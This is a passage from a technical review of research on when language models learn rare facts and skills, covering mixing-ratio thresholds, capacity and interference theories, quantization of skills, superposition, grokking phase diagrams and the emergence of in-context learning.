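| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

Accuracy rises steeply rather than jumping. It starts to rise at a fairly definite ratio and then gains between 6 and 20 points with each 0.05 increase in the ratio. The larger models' accuracy rose more than twice as much between ratios of 0.3 and 0.4, but they also had four times as many people to memorise, so we can't tell whether size alone made the transition sharper. The average could also hide sharp thresholds for individual facts if those thresholds fall at different ratios.

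All-or-nothing marking could have steepened these curves, but the validation loss showed the same break, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation.

Training for longer did not remove the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model was trained at a low ratio on 512 billion tokens, 16 times the usual amount. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, yet the model memorised almost nothing. Even at a ratio of 0.1, a run of that length includes 51 billion tokens of biographies, more than three times the 14 billion in the shorter run that reached 58%. The biographies' share of the data therefore mattered, not just how often they appeared in training. Extending a 410-million-parameter run fourfold gave a similar result, but this is weaker evidence because the run reached only about 200 exposures per biography.

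Gu and colleagues found that as the ratio r fell, the training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew exponentially in 1/r or faster. If a model needed only a fixed number of exposures to each biography, halving r would double the steps. Under an exponential law, if lowering r from 1/2 to 1/3 multiplies the required steps by five, lowering it from 1/2 to 1/4 multiplies them by 25, and lowering it from 1/2 to 1/5 multiplies them by 125. Learning at a low ratio can therefore be possible in principle but require more training than any realistic budget allows. The position of the boundary depends only weakly on the length of training.

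The researchers attribute the threshold to the model's limited capacity. Below the threshold, the model reduces its total loss more by improving on web text than by storing biographies. This explanation would also apply to learning a procedure, and they found a similar threshold for calculating the slope of a line through two points. They also extended the biography experiments to models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using smaller sets of people.

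### Two hidden rules at much lower frequencies

Few real skills make up a quarter of a training corpus. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) explored much lower frequencies with OLMo, a model design whose training code and data are public. They trained models at five nominal sizes (4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters) on up to 210 billion tokens. The smallest model actually has 7.0 million parameters and the largest has 4.7 billion.

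The team picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model is given two of these tokens and has to produce one of two label tokens, depending on whether the first number is smaller. In the modular addition task, it has to produce the token for the last two digits of the sum, so 57 and 68 give 25. The researchers used half of each task's 10,000 possible pairs for training and half for testing, so a model could do well on the test only by inferring the hidden numbers or something equivalent.

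They inserted the training pairs at frequencies from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The table converts some of these frequencies for the comparison task, assuming 50,000 batches of 1,024 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long. A batch is the text a model processes between weight updates.

| Frequency | Examples per batch | Examples in the whole run | Average exposures per training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
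| 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in every 10 batches | 5,000 | 1 |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 50,000 | 10 |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 500,000 | 100 |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 5 million | 1,000 |

The results form four heat maps, one for training loss and one for test accuracy on each task, with size and frequency as the axes. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes the learned cells as lying almost entirely at the larger sizes and higher frequencies. The boundary between learned and unlearned cells is therefore tilted, and larger models learn tasks at frequencies where smaller ones fail. The trade-off runs in the same direction as in the biography experiments, where a larger model needed a smaller ratio.

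Modular addition was much harder. Only the larger models learned to solve new pairs, through grokking, and only at the higher frequencies. To compare task-related features across model sizes, Huang and colleagues used a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the comparison task but 7.8 × 10⁻³ for modular addition. The boundaries of two tasks can evidently lie far apart on the same phase diagram, even when the tasks use the same 100 tokens and the same number of examples.

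At task frequencies between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, task loss fell with general language loss in roughly the same way at every model size, so even small models could represent the comparison task. Their failures at lower frequencies must therefore come from how training on the mixture proceeds, not from a lack of capacity.

### Rare tasks and the loss axis

These runs also test Du and colleagues' proposal that pretraining loss alone determines what a model can do. Huang and colleagues plotted each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on ordinary web text. At the higher frequencies, the curves for different sizes lay close together, so web-text loss was enough to predict task loss. Larger models reached each point on the shared curve with less data.

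At a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the curves separated. Smaller models followed the same curve as the larger ones at first, then left it one after another as their task loss stopped falling. Beyond that point, a larger model did better on the task than a smaller model with the same general loss. The larger models also reached a lower task loss for the same total compute, so their advantage didn't come only from using more compute per token.

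A loss threshold could work well for common skills but fail for rare ones. The phase boundary for a rare task does not follow a contour of the general loss law, so two models with equal loss can lie on opposite sides of it. A phase diagram for a rare task therefore needs model size and task frequency as separate axes.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

Huang and colleagues first worked out an explanation in a simpler network, where N neurons are shared among 32 artificial regression tasks. Solving a task takes several features, some more important than others. They proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility,

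u = π · λ,

where π is the frequency of the task and λ is the importance of the feature to it. Suppose that the kth task has a frequency proportional to 1/k and that a task's jth feature has an importance proportional to 1/j². The main feature of the rarest task then has a utility of 1/32 on this scale. Another 43 features have higher utilities, among them the fifth feature of the most common task, so a network with fewer than 44 neurons will leave the rarest task out altogether.

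Their map of width against task frequency matched this prediction. Extending training from 100,000 to 1 million steps didn't help a network learn the tasks it had left out, much as longer training didn't help the small biography models. When the researchers also varied how many features the tasks needed, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning. A network could learn a simpler task before a more complex one that was more common.

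Utility determines what the best network contains, but a network also has to find that solution from examples that are far apart. In the simplest case, one neuron serves a common task and a rare one. Let θ be the small angle by which a rare example has turned the neuron towards the rare task. Each common example then turns it back, and after G of them the angle is

θ_G ≈ (1 − 2η)^G · θ₀ ≈ e^(−2ηG) · θ₀,

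where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, about 13% of the angle is left after 100 common examples and practically nothing after 1,000. The next rare example starts again from the beginning. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop. With two neurons, each can specialise in one task, and the rare task survives.

Larger networks also benefit because common tasks stop pulling on the weights once mastered. In the regression model, this pull is at most proportional to the square root of the common-task signal still unlearned, so reducing that signal by a factor of 100 lowers the limit on the pull by a factor of 10. A wide network can learn the common tasks almost completely and still have neurons left over, so later updates do little damage to what it has learned about rare tasks.

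If this account is right, the spacing of examples should matter even when their total number stays the same. To test this, the team withheld a rare task from the regression networks for up to 1,280 steps, then supplied all the missing examples in one batch. Longer gaps reduced how much of the task the networks retained at the end of training, and the reduction was far larger in narrow networks. The team ran a similar test on OLMo by inserting N examples every N batches, with N set to 1, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long ones raised the task loss.

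The OLMo result alone doesn't establish forgetting. Bundling 100 examples into one batch also leaves the task in only one update in 100, which could slow learning even if the model forgot nothing. Measurements taken between batches are stronger evidence of forgetting. In narrow regression networks, knowledge of the rare task rose at each injection and fell back to almost nothing before the next, while wide networks kept part of each gain and built on it. The larger OLMo models also retained more of the improvement between injections.

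The researchers then looked for interference in the gradients, the directions in which each batch pushes the weights. They chose the neurons in the first layer that responded most strongly to the comparison task and computed the direction that would most improve performance on it. They compared this with the actual gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On batches containing the task, the full gradient had a similarity of 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. Both values are small, but the larger model's gradient pointed fairly consistently toward improving the task.

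In the 1-billion-parameter model, the part of the gradient that came from ordinary text was almost perpendicular to the task direction, with a similarity of 0.00008 ± 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09, so ordinary text moved the task's neurons by large and erratic amounts. This interference looks more like noise that drowns out a weak signal than a consistent push against the task, because the average similarity is positive.

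Some of this difference follows from geometry, because two random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. This fits the explanation that wider networks have more room. But the gradient evidence is correlational and covers only three models, one task and one layer. A stronger test would be to remove the interfering part of the gradient in a small model and check whether the model then learns the rare task.

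### How sharply each grid locates its boundary

The two studies cover different parts of the map, and their grids suit different questions.

| | Gu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Recalling facts from training | Applying a hidden rule to new pairs |
| Model sizes | 14 million to 410 million parameters in the main sweep | Five, from 7.0 million to 4.7 billion parameters |
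| Share of the training data | About 10% to 45% | 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Usual training length | 32 billion tokens | Up to 210 billion tokens |
| Spacing near the boundary | Ratio steps of 0.05 | Frequencies about ten times apart for comparison |
| Seeds | Three for the 70-million-parameter models | No repeated OLMo runs reported |

The spacing between tested settings limits how well each study can measure the sharpness of a boundary. In the biography experiments, the 70-million-parameter models went from 0.8% to 58% while the ratio rose by a factor of only 1.8. On a grid with tenfold steps, the same rise could occur between two neighbouring cells and would look like a jump. The OLMo maps therefore show that a boundary exists and which way it tilts, but not whether it is abrupt. They locate it to within about a factor of ten in frequency and, between the 20-million and 300-million-parameter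 models, a factor of 13 in size.

Neither study has enough seeds to measure the probability of success. If 20% of runs at some setting would succeed, three runs would still all fail 51% of the time. The broad pattern in the OLMo maps is more reliable than any single cell, because it holds across many runs and both tasks.

The two experiments also vary frequency in different ways. Raising the biographies' share from 10% to 45% cuts the competing web text from 90% to 55% of the data, whereas inserting one comparison example per batch leaves the web text practically unchanged. The biographies also require learning far more, with 1.6 million facts about 320,000 invented people, while the comparison rule requires learning only how 100 tokens are ordered, which takes about 525 bits to write down. These differences help explain why one boundary lies near a quarter of the data and the other near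 a millionth, so neither number is a general threshold for language models.

Both groups held the total training length fixed in their main sweeps, so a higher share also meant more examples. The 512-billion-token run and the tests with different gaps partly separate the effects of share and count. *Hubble* (2025), which trains a set of models for studying memorisation, inserts the same test passages, some repeated 256 times, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The number of copies stays the same while their share of the corpus falls from 0.08% to 0.016%. Adding that comparison to a size-by-frequency grid would show whether the boundary depends mainly on the share or on the count.

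Huang and colleagues also used the same initial learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁴, at every size. This may have put the small models at a disadvantage, because small models often train best at a higher rate. The smallest model had 8 layers and the others had 16. The boundary might fall somewhere else on a map made with the best learning rate for each size.

Huang and colleagues stress that the OLMo tests did not include larger models, over-trained ones or extreme task frequencies. At 210 billion tokens, the smallest model was trained on about 30,000 tokens per parameter, but the largest on 45. The tests also varied task frequency but not complexity, which the researchers had no good way to define for natural tasks. They present interference as one cause among several, alongside what a network can represent and how efficiently it uses data.

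### More phases than success and failure

A model that fails a task may still be following a consistent strategy. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained 163-million-parameter models to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. They mixed example sentences into natural text, for a total of 1.1 billion tokens, and used three seeds per setting. At each checkpoint, they fitted a statistical model to find what best predicted the network's choices: how often each country had appeared in training, its position in the question, or its actual area.

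Early in training, the networks picked the country they had seen more often. When example sentences made up none or 0.01% of the data, the networks then came to favor one position and never learned to compare areas. At 0.1%, the position bias was briefer, and they started using the true areas after about 2,500 steps. At 1%, they skipped the position bias and started using the true areas within the first 1,000 steps. The failing region of a map can thus contain distinct phases that can't be distinguished by an accuracy score near chance.

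Chan and colleagues conclude that the correct method appears only above a critical density of task data, and cite the biography experiments as similar evidence. The two settings on either side of that density are ten times apart, so the transition could be gradual. The lower setting may also have contained too few examples. It had about 110,000 tokens of task data, or some 5,500 sentences at 20 tokens each, while 215 countries and territories form about 23,000 pairs.

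The boundary's position probably also depends on how examples are distributed within the task. In natural text, a few countries account for most mentions. When Chan and colleagues evened out the mentions in both the natural text and the example sentences, the early preference for familiar names nearly disappeared and the correct method emerged sooner. They then examined OLMo-2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text without added examples. The same strategies appeared in the same order, although some were missing for certain tasks and model sizes.

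## Theory of where a boundary lies and how sharp it is

In the pretraining experiments, models began to memorise biographies when these made up about a quarter of the data, but could learn a rule for comparing 100 tokens from about a millionth of it. A useful theory should explain both figures and predict how the boundary moves as models grow. The most directly tested theory treats training as dividing a model's limited storage among everything in the data. It predicts the boundary's slope fairly well and its width less well. Other theories differ on whether a small model drops a rare skill entirely or keeps a weak version of it.

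### When a fact is worth storing

Gu and colleagues analyse an ideal learner that minimises its average loss while storing at most M bits of information about its training data. They cite Allen-Zhu and Li's measurement that real networks store about two bits per parameter, so M is roughly proportional to model size.

Suppose that a share f of all the learner's predictions depend on one particular fact, and that the fact contains H bits of information. A learner that lacks the fact loses H bits each time it comes up, so storing it lowers the average loss by f·H. Storing it also uses up H bits of capacity. The gain per bit is therefore

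f·H / H = f.

Because H cancels, the drop in loss per stored bit depends only on how often a fact comes up. A birth date in the biographies holds about 15 bits and a birthplace about 8, but if they come up equally often, storing a bit of either lowers the loss by the same amount. A learner trained only on equally common facts therefore has no threshold, since its loss falls steadily with each extra bit until it has stored everything.

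Web text is different because its returns diminish. If a learner that spends all its capacity on web text has a loss of C + A·M^(−α), one more bit lowers the loss by

αA · M^(−(α+1)).

This marginal value is high for a small learner and falls as the learner grows. While it exceeds f, the learner does best to spend every bit on web text. A fact becomes worth storing when

f > αA · M^(−(α+1)),

so the threshold frequency is proportional to M^(−(α+1)). The full version also multiplies the value of web text by its share of the data, which makes little difference when the facts take up only a small share.

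### Testing the slope on invented people

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 invented people into 100 groups and made the most common group appear 1,000 times as often as the rarest, so a single run tested a wide range of frequencies at one model size. The biographies made up 1% of the training data. The threshold was the frequency of the most common group on which accuracy was below 80%.

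The threshold frequency fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152. A separate fit to the loss on web text gave α ≈ 0.283, so the theory predicted an exponent of 1.283.

| Increase in model size | How much rarer a learnable fact can be, by the measured slope | By the predicted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 10 times | 14 times | 19 times |
| 100 times | 200 times | 370 times |

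The prediction is accurate for a modest increase in size, but its error compounds over larger increases. Taken literally, the measured slope would imply an α of 0.152, about half the fitted value.

The theory also predicts that a model can learn more facts from a dataset after some of them are deleted. Each fact's frequency is the dataset's share of the training text divided by the number of facts in it, so deleting some makes the rest more frequent and can push them over the threshold. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies at mixing ratios up to 0.3. When the researchers deleted three quarters of the biographies and kept the ratio the same, accuracy on the whole set rose to 23.5%, so the model had learned nearly all of those that remained. Accuracy reached 39.8% when they kept 56.25% of the biographies but fell back to near zero when they kept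 62.5%, which made each fact only 10% rarer. These are single runs, but they would be hard to explain without a threshold.

A similar method worked on real Wikipedia biographies. The researchers added terse records of each person's name, birth date and occupation without increasing the total share of biographical text. This roughly tripled the frequency of each fact and led a 410-million-parameter model to learn 20 times as many facts.

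The theory can also connect the two boundaries from the pretraining experiments. The 70-million-parameter models began to memorise biographies at a ratio of about 0.3, when each fact appeared about once in 100 million tokens. By the predicted slope, a 370-million-parameter model should need only about an eighth of the gain per bit. The comparison rule takes about 525 bits to write down and saves at most one bit per example, so its examples would have to appear about 6 × 10⁻⁷ times per token. This falls between 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, the range in which the OLMo models of different sizes began to diverge. The check is rough, because a network surely needs more than 525 bits to store and apply the rule. But it suggests why a small model might fail to learn a rule that it has ample room for, since using the same bits for ordinary text lowers the loss more.

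### Thresholds for facts in released models

Gu and colleagues also looked for the power law in public models using PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata. They used the monthly page views of the related Wikipedia article as a substitute for each fact's frequency in the training data. For each model, they started from the most popular questions and worked down until overall accuracy fell below 60%. They took the popularity at that point as the model's threshold.

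In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the threshold generally fell as model size increased, following a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes. A fit to 30 models, including versions trained to follow instructions, closely predicted the thresholds of the OLMo family.

This evidence is weaker than the test with invented people. Page views measure what people look up, which may differ from what web pages mention. Each family has only a few sizes, and many smooth curves look straight over a few points. The slopes also varied between families, so the check supports a threshold that falls with size but does not confirm the exponent α + 1. The researchers inverted the 30-model fit to estimate GPT-4's size and got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. The fit can't locate a boundary precisely when its estimate of model size is uncertain by a factor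 of 40.

### How sharp a storage threshold should be

The theory predicts that once a learner's capacity reaches the threshold M₀, every additional bit stores facts until all of them are stored. If the facts contain H_tot bits in total, the amount learned rises linearly with capacity between M₀ and M₀ + H_tot, without a jump. The curve has a corner at each end of this range, like the kink that Du and colleagues found when they plotted benchmark scores against loss.

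The same reasoning gives the width of the transition when the mixing ratio r varies at a fixed model size. Between the first fact learned and the last, the ratio of biographies to web text, r/(1 − r), has to grow by a factor of

(1 − H_tot/M)^(−(α+1)).

The 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits, and a 70-million-parameter model can hold 140 million at two bits per parameter. The factor is then 1.15, so a model that began to learn at a ratio of 0.25 should reach full accuracy by 0.28. The real models reached only 58% at 0.45. Chance can't explain the difference, because the standard deviation across the three seeds was at most about 3 points. The measure of capacity matters more, since only about 19 million of the model's parameters lie outside the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. If only those parameters store facts, the predicted transition ends at about 0.38,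 which is still too early.

Unfinished training is a likely cause, because the theory describes where training would end up and every real run stops earlier. Near the threshold, a bit of capacity reduces the loss by almost the same amount whether it is used for facts or for web text. Moving capacity between them therefore improves the loss very little, and training may do it very slowly. Consistent with this, the number of steps needed grew very quickly as the ratio fell.

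### Features that compete for neurons

Huang and colleagues count capacity in whole neurons. Under their ordering theorem, the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility (task frequency times feature strength).

The proof considers what happens when one neuron turns from a common feature of utility μ towards a rare one of utility u. Turning it by an angle θ changes the loss by

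(μ − u) · sin²θ.

If u is larger than μ, the loss keeps falling as the neuron turns, up to a right angle, so the neuron should switch completely. If u is smaller, any turn raises the loss, so a half-turned neuron is never the best solution. A rare feature can most easily displace the weakest common feature in the network, which is weaker in wider networks. The critical width for the rare feature is therefore the smallest N at which the Nth common feature has a utility no greater than u.

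The researchers checked this with 32 tasks, each with a single feature of the same strength. The kth most common task had a frequency proportional to 1/k², so a network should need k neurons to learn it. They trained networks at 17 widths from 1 to 64, and the networks first learned each task at the predicted width, to within the spacing of the widths tested.

In this theory, a small increase in a task's frequency at a fixed width can make the best network jump from ignoring the task's feature to representing it fully. Kadanoff's argument that finite systems have no jumps does not apply, because it concerns a smooth sum over all possible arrangements, while the theorem concerns only the best one. Noise in training would smooth the jump. The storage theory gives a gradual rise for a dataset of many facts, because a learner can store only some of them. For a single fact the rise would be very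 narrow, because one fact takes up so little of the capacity.

When Huang and colleagues made the rarer tasks more complex, the boundary no longer moved in one direction as frequency fell. Capturing 90% of a task's signal took 2 features for the simplest task and 12 for the most complex. The rarest task's third feature was strong enough for networks to learn it before some weaker features of more common tasks. Utility still predicted the loss on each task.

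### How many steps make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extend the idea of all-or-nothing learning to everything a language model knows. They propose that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, which they call quanta, and that a network learns them in order of how often they help with a prediction. If the frequency of skill k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a network that has learned the first n skills has a remaining loss proportional to

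Σ k^(−(α+1)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−α) / α.

This is a smooth power law, although each skill arrives in a single step. The next skill removes a fraction α/n of the remaining loss, so the steps soon become too small to see. The table uses α = 0.4.

| Skills learned | Frequency of the last skill, relative to the first | Remaining loss, relative to the first row | Share of remaining loss the next skill removes |
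|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 100% | about 4% |
| 100 | 0.16% | 40% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.006% | 16% | 0.04% |

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size M. The rarest skill a model can learn then has a frequency proportional to M^(−(α+1)), as in the storage theory. Both theories rest on comparing the value of the next skill with the slope of the loss curve, so their agreement is not independent evidence for either.

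The theories differ on the role of data. Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, whatever its size. On a plot of parameters against tokens, the boundary for each skill is then a right-angled corner, with one minimum for size and another for data. With α = 0.283, a skill ten times rarer needs ten times the data and about six times the parameters. A loss threshold instead gives a curved boundary, along which extra data can partly replace parameters. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real networks allow such trade-offs and that larger ones learn more from the same data, so the true corner is probably rounded.

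"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes an experiment in which average loss followed a power law, even though loss on a typical subtask stayed high up to some network size or amount of data and then dropped. The researchers trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to report whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The results were noisier when the researchers varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, possibly because the random starting weights affected which subtasks a network learned.

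The evidence from language models is much less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it fell across several sizes. This fits the theory if most predictions draw on many skills, but it would also fit learning that is gradual throughout. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which seems to contain the quantization model as a limiting case, suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. Even the sharp drops could be due to chance, because Michaud and colleagues had only one run at each size.

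They also tried to measure the frequencies of the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those whose gradients pointed in similar directions, on the assumption that similar gradients mean the model uses the same skill. The sizes of the groups should then follow the same power law as the frequencies of the skills. Pythia's loss curve implied an exponent of −1.08, and the groups gave about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That range runs from −1.04 to −1.44, so the test could hardly have failed. It would also have included the exponent of −1.35 implied by an α of 0.35, the value usually fitted to the Chinchilla models.

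### Storing everything with interference

A network may be able to keep all its features, even when they outnumber its dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model represents more than 50,000 tokens as directions in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Storing features along overlapping directions is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

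In experiments on a small network that compresses a long list of features and then reconstructs it, changing the weight decay moved the network between two regimes. In weak superposition, the network represents the most common features cleanly and drops the rest. Its loss depends on the total frequency of the dropped features, as in the quantization model. In strong superposition, the network represents all the features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. When many feature directions are packed into a network of width m, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. This holds for a wide range of feature frequency distributions, but not for those that fall off very steeply.

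The two strategies predict different outcomes for a rare skill.

| | The network drops rare features | The network stores them with interference |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | No trace of the skill | A faint, error-prone version |
| As width increases | No change up to a critical width, then a jump | Errors shrink steadily, roughly as 1/width |
| Sharp rise in accuracy | Appears in continuous scores too | Comes from the cut-off in the scoring rule |

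Measurements suggest that language models represent tokens with interference rather than dropping the rare ones. In four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, Liu, Liu and Gore found that the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of −0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models. Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1, so the loss would have fallen much more slowly with width if the models had dropped rare tokens. The average squared overlap in the models' output layers also shrank roughly in inverse proportion to width.

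These results are only indirect evidence about skills. The analysis treats each token as a feature and leaves out the transformer layers, where most of the computation takes place. A loss that falls as 1/width could also have other causes. The researchers mention an earlier model in which many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, which average out as parts are added.

For facts, the biography experiments favour dropping, because the threshold appeared in the validation loss as well as in accuracy. If interference were the only cause, that loss would have improved steadily.

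The other experiments do not settle the question. The regression networks of Huang and colleagues dropped rare features completely, but they were linear and nearly all their inputs were active at once. Superposition helps most when few features are active together, so it would have been of little benefit to these networks. In the OLMo runs at low task frequency, the smaller models' loss on the comparison task levelled off at different values. If each model had either learned the whole task or missed it, the failing models should have levelled off at the same value. Partial storage could explain the spread, but so could a task made up of several smaller skills.

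Each account may be right about a different part of a network. For example, a model could keep a usable direction for a rare surname without storing the birthday of anyone who has it.

### Where the assumptions fail

The storage theory assumes an optimal learner, for which only a fact's share of the data matters. The biography experiments partly support this: their general pattern held across a fourfold range of batch sizes and a sixteenfold range of peak learning rates, and learning depended on how often a fact appeared per token, not per update. But when Huang and colleagues presented the same number of examples in widely spaced bursts, their models learned less. An optimal learner would have been unaffected, so a boundary for very rare tasks also depends on forgetting, which the theory leaves out.

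The proof also assumes that facts and web text contain entirely separate information. This is reasonable for facts about invented people but not for most skills. A model that has learned to read numbers and follow instructions from web text already has part of what it needs for a word problem. If the shared part covers 90% of the bits a skill requires, adding the skill takes a tenth as many bits and its threshold frequency is ten times lower. Shared parts can also delay learning. Michaud and colleagues note that skills may depend on one another, in which case a model might not learn a common skill until it has learned a rarer one that the common skill builds on.

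The sharpest results come from facts that are all equally frequent, but real datasets are much more varied. With the measured slope of 1.152, a 100-fold difference in frequency between facts in a benchmark corresponds to a difference of about 55-fold in the model size at which they become learnable. Average accuracy would rise gradually over that range even if every fact had a perfectly sharp threshold. Differences in complexity and shared content would spread the thresholds further.

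Gu and colleagues therefore expect phase transitions to be less visible when developers mix a varied source such as Wikipedia into web text, although individual facts should still have thresholds. A smooth benchmark curve is weak evidence against these thresholds. A better test would be to group questions by how often their answers appear in the training data and plot a separate curve for each group. If the theory is right, each curve should be steeper than the average curve, and the curves for rarer facts should rise at larger model sizes.

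## Complete phase diagrams for small artificial tasks

Full pretraining runs cost too much to repeat for every point in a detailed phase diagram. With a tiny network and an artificial task, researchers can train a separate model at every point of a fine grid. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) trained 1,890 small transformers, one for each combination of 42 learning rates and 45 weight decays. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues ran all the experiments in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) on one workstation within a few days.

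For an artificial task, a researcher can often write down both the correct procedure and the shortcuts a network might use instead. The phase diagram can then show how a network solves the task as well as whether it does.

### Four phases of grokking

Power and colleagues discovered grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising, in networks trained to complete a table, such as one for addition modulo a prime number, from some of its entries. Liu and colleagues mapped the settings that produce it. Their simplest network gives each number a trainable list of values, called an embedding, and passes the sum of two numbers' embeddings to a decoder, which computes the answer. The axes of their main maps are the decoder's learning rate, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², and its weight decay, from 0 to 10 or 20.

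They assigned each run to a phase by checking when it passed 90% accuracy.

| Phase | Passes 90% on training examples within 100,000 steps | Passes 90% on unseen examples within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two is under 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

At a high learning rate, little weight decay led to memorisation, while strong weight decay led to confusion, in which the decoder could not fit the training examples. Grokking occupied a band between comprehension and memorisation, so Liu and colleagues regard it as a symptom of badly tuned settings. The same four phases appeared in a transformer that added numbers modulo 53 and in a network that classified handwritten digits. In the transformer, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during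 training, shortened the wait for generalisation to under 1,000 steps and eliminated grokking.

Some of these boundaries are conventions. Networks in the comprehension and grokking phases end up with the same ability, and only the 1,000-step limit separates them. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) instead requires a comprehending network to get at least 50% of unseen examples right by the time it reaches 95% on the training set. A run that gets only 20% of unseen examples right by then but masters the rest 400 steps later would count as comprehension under Liu's rule and as grokking under the 50% rule.

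The line between grokking and memorisation depends partly on when the experimenter stops. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* fits this boundary with

η = A/λ,

where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and A a constant. Each update shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ. Among the runs that grokked, the median run reached 80% accuracy when ηλ times the number of updates came to 0.92. By then, weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights to about 40% of their original size. If ηλ is below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, a typical run won't get that far in the 60,000 updates that the experiment allowed. Some of the networks on the memorisation side may therefore just be slow, and longer training would probably move the boundary.

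The amount of training data sets a boundary that longer training can't remove. Suppose the training set includes 6 + 8 = 14. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same total as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9 and answers 14 without having seen that sum. In Liu's theory, whenever two training sums have the same answer, their embeddings must have the same total, which gives one equation. Given enough of these equations, the embeddings must be evenly spaced along a line, and the network then adds every pair correctly. If there are too few, other arrangements fit the training set just as well.

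For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts a threshold at about 40% of the 55 possible sums, or 22 examples, and the experimental results matched this. It also predicts a training time of roughly 1/(ηg) steps, where g measures how quickly the slowest part of the arrangement forms. Below the threshold, g is usually zero, which makes the predicted training time infinite.

The boundaries also depend on the task and the model size. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), networks grokked four arithmetic operations at all six learning rates tested but never grokked two that were more complex. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), a transformer with 0.82 million parameters almost never grokked at weight decays below 0.0158, but grokked in roughly 90% to 100% of runs between 0.1 and 2. All its attention heads collapsed into the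 same pattern at a weight decay of 10, whereas a model with 85 million parameters collapsed this way at 1. The experiments did not yield a simple rule for how the critical weight decay changes with size.

### How many tasks a network needs before it can learn new ones

Few-shot prompting relies on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A model could do this by recognising a task it saw in training or by working out a new one. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for the boundary between these two behaviours.

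Each of their tasks is a list w of eight hidden numbers. The prompt contains up to 16 inputs x with outputs

y = w·x + noise,

and the transformer has to predict each output from the examples before it. The control parameter is the number of different tasks in the training data. For the order parameter, the researchers measured how far the network's predictions lay from those of two ideal methods. A memorising method knows only the training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, estimates w from the prompt alone and works equally well on new tasks.

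With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the memorising method and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of tasks rose, its predictions moved gradually towards those of ridge regression, which looks like a crossover. Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training sequences for each task. The extra data made the network less like ridge regression below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and more like it above that threshold. The change therefore becomes steeper with more data, and they infer a true phase transition in the limit of infinitely many sequences per task. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

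Networks above the threshold learn the more general solution, even though the memorising method would achieve a lower training loss.

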